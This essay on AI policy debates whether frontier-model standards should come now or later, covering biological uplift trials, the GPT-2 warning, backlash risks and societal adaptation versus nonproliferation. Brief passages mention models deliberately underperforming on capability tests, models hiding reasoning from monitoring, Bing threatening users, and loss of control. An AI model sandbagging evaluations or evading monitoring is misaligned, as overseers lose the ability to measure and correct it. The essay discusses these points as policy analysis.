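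In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in February 2026, Ball acknowledged that there were no safety or security standards for frontier models but opposed imposing any "at this time". He doubted that officials could design standards that improved on what the companies already did, and thought their attempts might well make safety worse. He welcomed the California and New York laws because they require developers to document their own assessments of catastrophic risk without telling them which safeguards to use.

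Ball wrote that those laws provide no one to check the documents. He compared them to a rule requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Within 24 hours of the first OpenAI release under SB 53, an activist group accused the company of breaking the law, and people argued about it online because no trusted body could settle the dispute. Ball expected the time for independent verification by private experts to come within a year or two.

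In June 2026 Dean Ball told Axios that he was joining OpenAI to lead a new team (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026), so he now works for a company that strict rules would cover. He has nevertheless moved towards supporting more government power. He signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from AI company employees, and told Berruezo (*Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, 2026) that governments should work out how they could slow AI development if they wanted to. He also warned in that interview that this power could become tyrannical if badly designed.

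### The evidence from biology

Advocates of early standards fear biological weapons most, but that harm has not yet been demonstrated. The best direct evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory during the summer of 2025. The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the day, with the models' filters for dangerous requests switched off.

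To succeed, a participant had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did all three. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

This result supports the case for waiting, because many people had inferred that novices would gain a great deal from AI, based on written tests on which models outscore experts. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the others would succeed.

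Still, the trial cannot show that the models were useless, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (69 per cent against 55) and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. An attacker would also need to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps into a single project, which the participants did not have to do.

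The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. By December 2026 these models were more than a year old, and developers had become more cautious about their successors. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its threshold for help with known types of chemical and biological weapons. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden change in advance.

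The classifications and the trial measure different things. A developer can place a model above a threshold because of its knowledge, or because the developer cannot rule out that it would help a novice, even if no novice has been observed succeeding with it. The trial measured novices' performance directly, but with models that are no longer considered frontier. Hong and colleagues published six months after the last session, and anyone who insists on evidence of this quality will usually get it after developers have replaced the models tested.

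### Who has to produce the proof

Showing that a model can hack is much quicker, since a tester can run it against a piece of software and see whether it gets in. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that requiring strong evidence favours risks that are easy to measure, whether or not they are the worst. Their example is social bias. Developers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group and train it to stop, but subtler prejudices survive in the associations it makes.

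People neglect unprecedented disasters in the same way. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and that record helped engineers discount safety warnings. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

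Casper and colleagues add that industries have long used demands for proof to put off regulation. They quote three calls for better evidence without naming the sources and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One comes from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter from members of Congress about SB 1047. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

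The resemblance to the tobacco industry is uncomfortable, but it does not settle the argument. The tobacco companies were disputing existing evidence, since the US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer. The direct evidence on AI-assisted pandemics is thin, and people with no financial interest in AI can honestly say so. Industry funding does not make a result wrong either. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, helped to fund the biology trial, but the researchers registered their main measure in advance and judged the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

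In the stronger part of the reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because registration, risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection would produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, of which the United States had fully adopted only one, a government AI institute, as of February 2025.

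Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the cost of unnecessary registration "practically negligible", since Dickinson and Frazier point out that a single environmental impact statement in the United States can cost $250,000 to $2 million. But by 2026 Ball agreed with much of their list. He supported disclosure and wanted outsiders to verify it. He still disagrees with Casper and colleagues, mostly about whether the law should require that verification now and what should happen when it turns up something alarming.

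### Evidence short of a catastrophe

Ball told 80,000 Hours that governments should usually react to problems, but he made an exception for quantum computers, which could break the codes that protect bank accounts and private messages. Governments can act before an attack happens because mathematicians can show that it would work, and engineers know what to replace the codes with. He put biosecurity and cyberdefence in the same class, though he thought those problems were less clearly defined. He already had all the evidence he wanted for defensive measures in those areas, such as monitoring for new diseases.

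Rules on the models themselves need a different kind of proof. In biology, repeating the trial with current models could provide much of it. Hong and colleagues designed theirs assuming that AI would raise the success rate from about 19 per cent to 40. If a new and larger trial found an effect of that size, it would demonstrate the danger while producing only a harmless virus. For hacking, a government could accept a controlled test in which a model breaks into well-defended systems without help.

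Those who favor waiting could say now which results would change their minds, and a legislature could pass a law that takes effect when a model produces those results. Leicht thinks this would work less well in practice than in theory. If a panel of experts decides when the law takes effect, companies cannot tell when the rules will start to apply. If the trigger is a specific test, developers can train their models to score just below the threshold, or the models can underperform on purpose. Politicians also get little credit for a law that does nothing for years. Yet Leicht is just as doubtful about waiting to see AI's effects in the world, because a new technique can raise capabilities so quickly that the evidence comes too late to use.

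Proof may also be getting harder to obtain. Ball told Berruezo that models can now do internally much of the reasoning they used to write down, which makes it harder for any company to guarantee what a newly trained model will and will not do. He suggested slowing AI progress for six to twelve months while researchers worked on ways to monitor AI.

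## The worry that alarms and rules can come too early

Some people accept that frontier models are becoming dangerous and that governments will have to regulate them, but want campaigners to hold back for now. They think early alarms and rules can make later ones less likely to succeed. People who give a warning that does not come true may lose credibility. If a minor incident happens too early, legislators may respond with weak rules and move on, or the public may conclude that such incidents are harmless. A push for strict rules may also provoke a backlash that leaves developers with worse safety practices when the danger arrives than if nobody had pushed.

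These worries need different remedies. Campaigners who fear for their credibility can choose their words more carefully, but that will not stop an accident from happening too soon.

### GPT-2 and the cost of a false alarm

In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI published only a much smaller version, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It said people might use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing. The phrase "too dangerous to release" came from media coverage, according to The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an open letter asking the company to publish the model.

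In May, OpenAI switched to a staged release of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes the plan, which was to publish progressively larger versions and study the risks between releases. MIT Technology Review reported that the February version was only 8 per cent of the size of the full model, which followed in November. By then other developers had built larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule because it wanted to give the developers of future, more powerful models a test case.

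At the time, the digital rights group EFF warned about the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up. The engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought the delay achieved little because others could easily replicate the work, but said it might set a useful precedent. The harms OpenAI feared did not appear that year.

Five years later, Jack Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic, reviewed the episode in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that everything on OpenAI's list did eventually happen, but mostly with much better models, much later, and with less serious effects than he had expected. OpenAI had compared machine-written news with real news, but had no experiment to support its warning about impersonation. Clark also thought he had been wrong to imagine what a malicious version of OpenAI would do.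 Hardly anyone had that much skill, and misuse became common only after companies built interfaces that anyone could use.

OpenAI was right about the kinds of misuse but wrong about when it would come, and people have criticized it for the timing ever since. In March 2025 the company suggested that its fears had been exaggerated, according to Fortune (2025), and its former policy lead, Miles Brundage, accused it of rewriting history. The comparison with GPT-2 came up again in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April, then in June released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, just over a week after confidentially filing to sell shares. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that Clark and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both worked on the GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of repeating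 the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

Marcus is right that the pattern looks similar, but his other argument, that "the world has not ended", proves little. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview for those two months and added safeguards before the wider release. Little would have happened whether the precautions worked or there was never any danger. Similarly, programmers spent years fixing the millennium bug, and when little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that there had been nothing to fix.

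The warnings also rested on very different evidence. Mythos Preview had found a flaw that people had missed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he expected the caution was justified this time, though he also said that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to create excitement about it.

More importantly, officials listened. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, talked about a "doomer industrial complex". By May 2026 the same administration was discussing a formal government review of new models before their release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Within weeks, Mythos had restored enough of whatever credibility people who warn about AI lost over GPT-2 for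 officials to take them seriously. That should reassure anyone worried about hacking, where a developer can show a sceptic the flaw. It is less reassuring about biological weapons, because nobody can safely give such a convincing demonstration.

### An incident that comes too soon

Suppose an AI-assisted attack shuts down a hospital's computers for a day and nobody dies. Congress might pay attention for a few weeks and pass a law on reporting such incidents, because a draft already exists, and members might then feel that they have dealt with AI. Or Congress might do nothing, and people might decide that these attacks are a nuisance like any other computer failure. Either way, a warning shot, an incident that falls short of the worst outcome but could persuade people to act, would be wasted.

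People who prefer to wait for evidence count on incidents like the one involving Hugging Face in 2026 to produce better laws. But the same incident could alarm one legislator and reassure another.

A weak law is a loss only if it replaces a stronger one, and it may instead make a stronger one easier to pass. Still, Leicht argued in July 2025 that modest proposals carry a political risk. Campaigners who call AI the biggest risk in history and then ask for minimal rules give politicians little reason to join them, because politicians who take up a frightening problem usually want to offer a solution of similar scale. He urged campaigners to rethink their proposals and develop fuller ones. Having these ready would also help if an incident came at a bad time, since legislators in a hurry tend to use whatever text is available.

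There is little evidence for this version of the worry. California and New York passed their disclosure laws without waiting for a disaster, so those laws did not use up the opportunity to legislate that a disaster can create.

### What Jack Clark wrote about backlash

In online discussions, people attribute to Clark the backlash argument, which is roughly that if a safety measure comes too early because someone misjudged when powerful AI would arrive, practices may be worse at the critical time. His original argument, in the March 2025 newsletter issue *Import AI 405* (Clark, 2025), is narrower and more undecided than this paraphrase.

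Clark wrote that he had so far recommended only steps that would be useful whether powerful AI arrived soon or in 2040, such as outside testing of models and better security at the leading companies. But he increasingly feared that it would arrive in late 2026 or 2027, in which case those steps would almost certainly not be enough. He then considered stronger measures that he might regret if this date proved wrong. Extreme security would make life unpleasant for a company's staff, and companies might abandon it after a while. Compulsory testing before release would be costly, and the fight over SB 1047 "felt like a preview" of the reaction to it. Publicising particular misuses could give someone the idea of trying them. It could also make him look alarmist and leave people less sensitive to later risks.

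Clark wrote the passage about regret while asking whether he ought to do more, and he said the questions had no obvious answers. Readers who saw only that passage took it as a case for doing less. One commenter in a LessWrong thread started by Mikhail Samin saw a tension between calling regulation premature and expecting very capable systems soon. If powerful AI is two years away, a rule adopted today can hardly be decades too early. But a backlash would have less time to die down.

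Clark gave no example of a company that had adopted extreme security and then dropped it, but he had better evidence from GPT-2. In his 2024 essay, he suspected that OpenAI's caution had led more people to copy the model to prove the company wrong. According to CSET, an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would publish it in defiance of OpenAI, though he later changed his mind.

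But while OpenAI's caution seems to have provoked some people, it also seems to have persuaded others to be cautious. Clark listed GROVER, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, among the systems that OpenAI's decision had encouraged. Yet according to OpenAI's August 2019 update, GROVER's makers also held back their larger versions and studied how to detect machine-written text. Hugging Face, which had built a chatbot on GPT-2, decided not to release its large model either.

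### Costs now, benefits later

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) gives the fullest account of the possible drawbacks of early campaigning. It reviews two years of work by safety organisations after the launch of ChatGPT. Leicht accepts that the risks are real but objects to "regulating what does not yet exist".

To win support for strict rules on future models, campaigners needed a vivid story about what those models might do. They usually hedged it carefully, but after a few rushed meetings and some news coverage, legislators remembered only the story. Leicht's main example was the story about AI-designed pathogens, which left some officials thinking the danger was far more urgent than the evidence supported. When studies then suggested that current models added little to the biological risk, the campaigners who had relied on that story lost credibility.

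Rules against future harms are also unpopular because companies have to deal with the paperwork at once, while the benefit, a disaster averted several years later, doesn't noticeably improve anyone's life. Opponents therefore find it easy to recruit. SB 1047's critics included smaller companies and academics who favoured open models, and most of them stayed opposed even after its supporters made large concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time, since they now knew one another and had practised their arguments. Opponents could also use the bill's endorsement by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to portray it as an attempt by workers to slow down a competitor.

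Leicht would have put the effort into government institutes that test models and build expertise. They provoke less opposition than binding rules, and officials may trust their advice when a danger becomes clearer. He conceded that his argument is weaker if AI improves in sudden jumps, without smaller harms first. He also thought anyone who believed 2022 to 2024 was the only chance should have pushed harder.

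His preference for institutes has held up well. On the first day of his second term, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring companies to share safety tests with the government. In June 2025 the administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the institute survived, and in May 2026, Platformer reported, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access to their models.

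### After the veto

Early campaigning for SB 1047 does not seem to have caused a lasting backlash. After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, its opponents had a year to prepare for the next attempt. But in July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium's opponents ranged from the Republican Marjorie Taylor Greene to the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Two months later, Newsom signed the milder SB 53.

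This is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the argument, that pushing for rules too early ruins the chances of later ones. Even Dean Ball, who had argued against SB 1047, supported its successor.

A weaker version of the worry still holds. Opponents of state rules had moved from fighting one bill to trying to block nearly all of them, and Leicht thought the moratorium fight had been much closer than the final count suggested. He wrote that campaigners had struggled to defend the states' right to pass laws because they could not say clearly which laws they wanted. In spring 2026, after the vote, officials were still urging Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI bills.

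SB 1047 may also have helped SB 53 by making it look moderate, though there is no way to test this. And these votes concern laws, while Clark's remark about security concerned companies' own practices, where the record is mixed. After GPT-2, the industry stopped withholding models and released them with safeguards instead, but Anthropic later withheld one when it thought the danger justified it.

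By June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried instead that rules were coming too late. He welcomed policymakers' new willingness to act, but feared that their early measures were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress.

### How many false alarms are worth it

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and at 500. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. The doctor had said only that nobody knew whether the smaller doses would kill, not that they would. Alexander thinks people made the patient's mistake about SB 1047 when they argued that earlier, smaller models had also worried campaigners and had turned out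 to be safe.

He also calculates how much a listener's trust should fall after a quiet period. Suppose the chance of disaster at each step is 2 per cent under one theory and zero under another, and the listener starts out thinking the two theories equally likely. After three steps without a disaster, the listener's confidence in the first theory should fall only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. If the chance under the first theory were 90 per cent, confidence in it should fall to about 0.1 per cent.

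This is why lost hedges matter so much. If a campaigner warns of a 2 per cent chance of harm and a legislator remembers 90 per cent, the legislator will stop listening after a few years without harm, which is reasonable given that memory. OpenAI gave no probabilities when it announced GPT-2, so nobody could work out how much trust it deserved to lose.

Alexander's example fits only dangers that grow. Any drug becomes toxic at some dose, and he expects AI will likewise become dangerous at some level of ability. By contrast, if someone predicts before every election that the winners will abolish democracy, repeated failures should count against the forecaster, because there is no reason to expect the risk to rise each time. The drug example also leaves out the drug's benefits. A doctor who tells the patient to stop at every dose may be preventing a cure, and many developers feel that regulation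 may likewise block AI's benefits.

Warnings can be worth giving even when most of them turn out to be false. Suppose that a warning does 1 unit of harm, an unheeded danger does 100, and a warning always prevents the harm from the danger. If *p* is the chance that the danger is real, a warning prevents 100 × *p* units of harm on average, so it is worth giving whenever *p* is above 1 per cent. At a 2 per cent chance, 50 warnings would include 49 false alarms on average, but together they would do 50 units of harm and prevent 100.

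A false alarm may also make the next warning less credible, which can change whether an early warning is worth giving. Suppose a danger today would do 100 units of harm and has a 2 per cent chance of being real, and people heed warnings 80 per cent of the time. A warning then prevents 1.6 units of harm on average, while giving it does 1 unit of harm. Now add a later danger, equally harmful, with a 20 per cent chance of being real. If a false alarm today cuts the chance that people heed the later warning from 80 to 70 per cent, it adds nearly 2 units of expected harm, and the early warning is no longer worth giving. If the chance falls only to 79 per cent, the added harm is about 0.2 units and the early warning is still worth giving. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real effect for AI. Washington changed its mind quickly in 2026, which suggests that the effect may be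 small when the later warning comes with good evidence.

The same calculation gives different people different answers. A hospital that would lose 500 units in a cyberattack, and can patch its computers for 2, should act on a warning with a 0.4 per cent chance of being right. A start-up that would pay 10 units to comply with a testing rule, and would bear only 20 of the losses from a disaster, will want a chance above 50 per cent. The two can agree about the danger and still disagree about whether the alarm came too early. A legislator may take the blame for a false alarm this year but have left office before any disaster, and so may never find it worthwhile to act.

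Campaigners often treat evidence that is strong enough for a warning as strong enough for a rule, even though rules have much greater downsides. OpenAI could end its GPT-2 experiment after nine months, but Clark feared that governments would never give back powers they had gained over AI, so he considered the harm a rule could do over many years.

An AI company can gain publicity or investment by calling its model dangerous, even when the chance of harm is zero. That is the serious point behind Marcus's complaint, and it applies even if Anthropic was sincere. Listeners can protect themselves by giving less weight to what a company says about its own model and more to evidence that outsiders can check, such as a working attack on software that the company did not write.

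## The case for preparing society instead of restricting access

Advocates of societal adaptation accept that dangerous capabilities appear at a few companies and then spread, but they would use most of the time before that spread to prepare the people and systems that might come under attack. They argue against nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy for preventing others from acquiring a dangerous technology. If a warning about an AI-designed virus turns out to be false, a government that stockpiled masks can still use them in the next natural epidemic, while a government that restricted AI models has gained much less.

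### The plan to restrict access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out an unusually full version of the nonproliferation plan. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which supplies training data, at the time. The plan aims to keep AI that could cause a catastrophe away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Another part of the strategy deals with rivalry between great powers.

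Under one proposal, governments would treat advanced chips much like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Software on a chip could also estimate the chip's location by timing signals from several known points. The estimate would be accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. The software could then switch off a smuggled chip.

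Companies would also guard their model weights well enough to stop terrorists, as well as employees who want to leak the weights on principle. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that American companies could keep out a superpower's spies without crippling themselves, partly because Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most of them. They worry more about weights being published than about a rival state stealing them. They propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

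Finally, developers would build safeguards into publicly available models. They would filter inputs and outputs and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also check customers' identities, so that a virologist could get help that an anonymous account could not. Government testers would try to break the safeguards, and a developer would be presumed partly responsible if someone used its model to cause great harm.

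Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that technologies that favour defenders should spread widely. They would restrict AI because they think attackers have the advantage in the two most worrying cases. A virus multiplies while researchers are still looking for a treatment, and power and water companies sometimes run software that nobody has patched for years or even decades.

### Toner's adaptation buffer

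Toner agrees that AI may make it much easier to attack infrastructure or release a new disease, that some people will try, and that society is not ready to stop them. But she does not think this means governments should try to prevent access indefinitely.

She objects that terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, meaning that the capability an attack requires stays the same while the cost of obtaining it falls. Controls on that capability therefore become more intrusive and less effective. Governments might begin by watching a few large data centres, then add universities and start-ups, and eventually have to watch anyone with a good gaming computer.

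Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and conclude that controlling chips would greatly limit what rogue actors can do. The correlation is a good reason to expect bigger models to be better, but the compute needed for a particular skill can still fall.

Toner would treat the window as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can still prepare. Governments could help power companies rework their security, plan for recovery from a large cyberattack, expand disease monitoring, and fund vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Toner is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity. She offers these examples to illustrate the scale of effort she has in mind and does not claim they are the right measures.

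She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability, and she values the existing practice of keeping new frontier models private for months or years before anyone publishes an equivalent. The other is to forecast the capability sooner, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people make a weapon.

Suppose researchers forecast a dangerous ability in January 2027, a company builds it in January 2028, and an open-weight model matches it in July 2028. Defenders would have 18 months to prepare. Delaying the open release by six months would give them 24 months, while making the forecast a year earlier would give them 30 without restricting anyone.

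Early forecasts can be wrong. Toner wrote in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, citing an OpenAI report that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. When Hong and colleagues tested novices in a laboratory that summer, they found no clear benefit from AI. A mistake like that does little harm if it leads to better disease monitoring, which is useful anyway, but it would be harder to excuse if it had led to a ban on a whole class of models.

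Toner concedes that very fast progress could defeat her approach. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic upheaval and international crises, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could leave no time to prepare, since someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. This is a serious weakness, but fast progress also shortens the time a restriction stays useful. Fast progress is a better argument for slowing AI development than for containing each capability after someone has built it.

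Toner also leaves out the danger that people will lose control of highly capable AI systems. Societies have long experience of criminals getting better tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than people. Someone who wants standards mainly to prevent loss of control can therefore accept everything she says about terrorists and still support standards.

The two sides are closer than Toner's title, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, suggests. She reads Hendrycks and his co-authors as wanting to prevent access indefinitely, but they write in the April 2025 version of their paper that nonproliferation "is not a permanent solution" and gives policymakers time to make society more resilient. Still, they devote a chapter to restrictions and only a few lines to how to use that time, and they set no end date for their proposed ban on publishing virologist models.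 Toner finds that many other supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want only to delay open releases by a year or two. Some of them worry at least as much about AI takeover, and she suspects they emphasize terrorism because it sounds more respectable.

### Where preparation can interrupt a harm

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation therefore assumes that attackers already have the model. The definition excludes training a model to refuse requests, which changes what the model will do, and delaying its release, which changes who has it.

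Bernardi and his co-authors divide the path to harm into five steps. A developer builds a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Adaptation can act just before each of the last three steps, through interventions they call avoidance, defence and remedy, respectively.

Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's employees, hoping to trick one of them into giving away access to its computers. Suppose the company makes weapons:

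- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' names and contact details, and the police can make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train staff to spot suspicious emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy limits the damage after a break-in. If the criminal steals weapon designs and sells them to a foreign state, false documents that the company planted among the real ones may mislead the buyer. The government can also give engineers reasons not to work for the buyer, since designs are often hard to use without people who know how to build from them.

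Partial measures can together stop most attacks. If each of these three layers stopped half of the attacks that reached it, only 125 of 1,000 planned attacks would do serious damage, though that would still be far too many if each could start an epidemic. The calculation also makes the optimistic assumption that the layers fail independently. A criminal skilled enough to get past one layer may also be better at getting past the next.

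Unlike restricting models, adaptation doesn't interfere with their beneficial uses. Removing virology from a model's training might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists trying to cure diseases. Adaptations such as backup power for hospitals also improve safety whether an attacker used a frontier model, an old open-weight model or no AI at all.

Supporters of adaptation often draw a comparison with road safety. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an introductory essay, credits crumple zones, seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving with reducing deaths on the road. These measures show how many modest changes can work together, but they don't clearly favour adaptation over rules for developers. Carmakers had to build the seatbelts and airbags into their products, and the closest equivalent in AI is a safeguard that a developer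 builds into a model. Complaints about car safety also didn't peak until 1965, more than half a century after cars went on sale.

### The price of a lasting ban

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposed resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, as their main answer to catastrophic risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They returned to the subject in May 2026, after the journalist Derek Thompson argued that AI's unpredictable abilities justify "extraordinary" government action. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they judge how extraordinary a measure is by how far it guards against harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who make tools rather than people who misuse them, and bypasses the normal democratic process.

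Kapoor and Narayanan use nuclear nonproliferation as their main example of how much effort it takes to restrict access to a technology. It took an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Governments could at least partly enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They see no similar physical bottleneck for AI, since the main techniques are well known and a hostile state can match frontier models within months.

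Chips are the nearest equivalent, and a few companies dominate their production. But AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) points to reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China, and to more efficient methods that reduce the need for them. Export controls may still give the country imposing them some time before others catch up, but it must then decide how to use that time. Joe Khawam, who is more sympathetic to restriction, argues in Lawfare's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that controls can still work at the right chokepoints, even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

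Kapoor and Narayanan expect a government determined to prevent access to keep tightening its rules. It would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps access to models that companies host, and possibly the movement of researchers between countries. They ask supporters of strong intervention to say where they would stop. Three weeks after their essay appeared, export controls made Anthropic withdraw Fable and Mythos in June. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, officials acted after Amazon told them about a way around Fable's safeguards. The controls came suddenly but kept the models off the market only briefly, so this case does not support the claim that one restriction leads to a harsher one.

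The essay also cites the American government's attempt to restrict encryption software. Officials feared the software would help criminals communicate in secret, so they imposed export controls and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action later ended the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption. The case is a good warning that a ban can block valuable uses. But encryption mainly protects people from attack, so it should have spread freely under the test that Hendrycks and his co-authors propose. Its history is weak evidence about how to treat a tool that mainly helps attackers.

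Programs that find software flaws automatically are a closer comparison. They have long been better at this than unaided people, and anyone can download them. These programs have helped defenders a great deal, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they want to test. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier changes in computer security were painful, and that teenagers could once knock major shopping sites offline.

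In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), the cybersecurity writer Joshua Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power and control the software under attack. Companies can monitor and block attackers who use closed models, so attackers are unlikely to rely on these when they can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Restricting the best closed models would therefore mostly hold back defenders. However, defenders' greater numbers are less reassuring than they sound, because an attacker may need only one flaw that the defenders missed.

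### Who has to install the defences

Adaptation requires thousands of hospitals, schools, councils and utilities to act, many of them short of money and staff, while a rule on frontier developers requires only a handful of companies to act. Kapoor and Narayanan concede much of this. Their approach needs Congress to provide money, agencies to work together and warnings to reach small organisations quickly, and they write that the federal government "isn't exactly well known for being competent" at such tasks. They suspect that restrictions appeal to politicians partly because the president can impose them alone. They propose repairing ordinary government, which is sensible but may not be finished before frontier capabilities spread.

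Even a free, finished security fix takes time to reach everyone. Some power and water systems cannot stop running for an update, some depend on old programs that an update would break, and some run software whose maker has gone out of business. In October 2026, researchers using AI found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *The Hackening* that attackers could take over the server of any unpatched site. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) described a wave of such discoveries that strained the people who respond to attacks. He took the strain as a sign that the system was working, but expected the rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off.

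Slow and uneven defence is still worth having when the damage stays local. If 9,500 of 10,000 water companies secure their systems, most customers are safe. Uneven defence protects less well against disease, because an outbreak in one badly prepared city can spread to well-prepared ones.

Some harms also have no ready defence. Many viruses have no cure, and scientists have warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms with reversed molecular structures that might escape the immune defences of people and animals. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare the hope of a complete defence to the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile-defence project that never made nuclear missiles obsolete despite heavy spending.

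Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at those points, for example by screening orders for synthetic genes. Protective equipment also works even when nobody knows which germ to expect. These are good reasons to prepare, but they don't show that preparation will be enough. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

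The objection that does most to bring the two camps together is that defenders depend on developers for information. A hospital cannot prepare for an AI capability it has not heard about, and the developer usually learns of it first. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check whether it worked. The first step relies on news of large training runs, tests of unreleased models, data on how people use AI and reports of incidents. Developers control much of this information, and Toner's buffer likewise depends on trials that companies chose to run. In 2024, Britain's AI Safety Institute was still struggling to get access to frontier models before release. If companies stop sharing what they find, defenders may lose most of their time to prepare before they learn that a new capability exists.

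### Common ground with early standards

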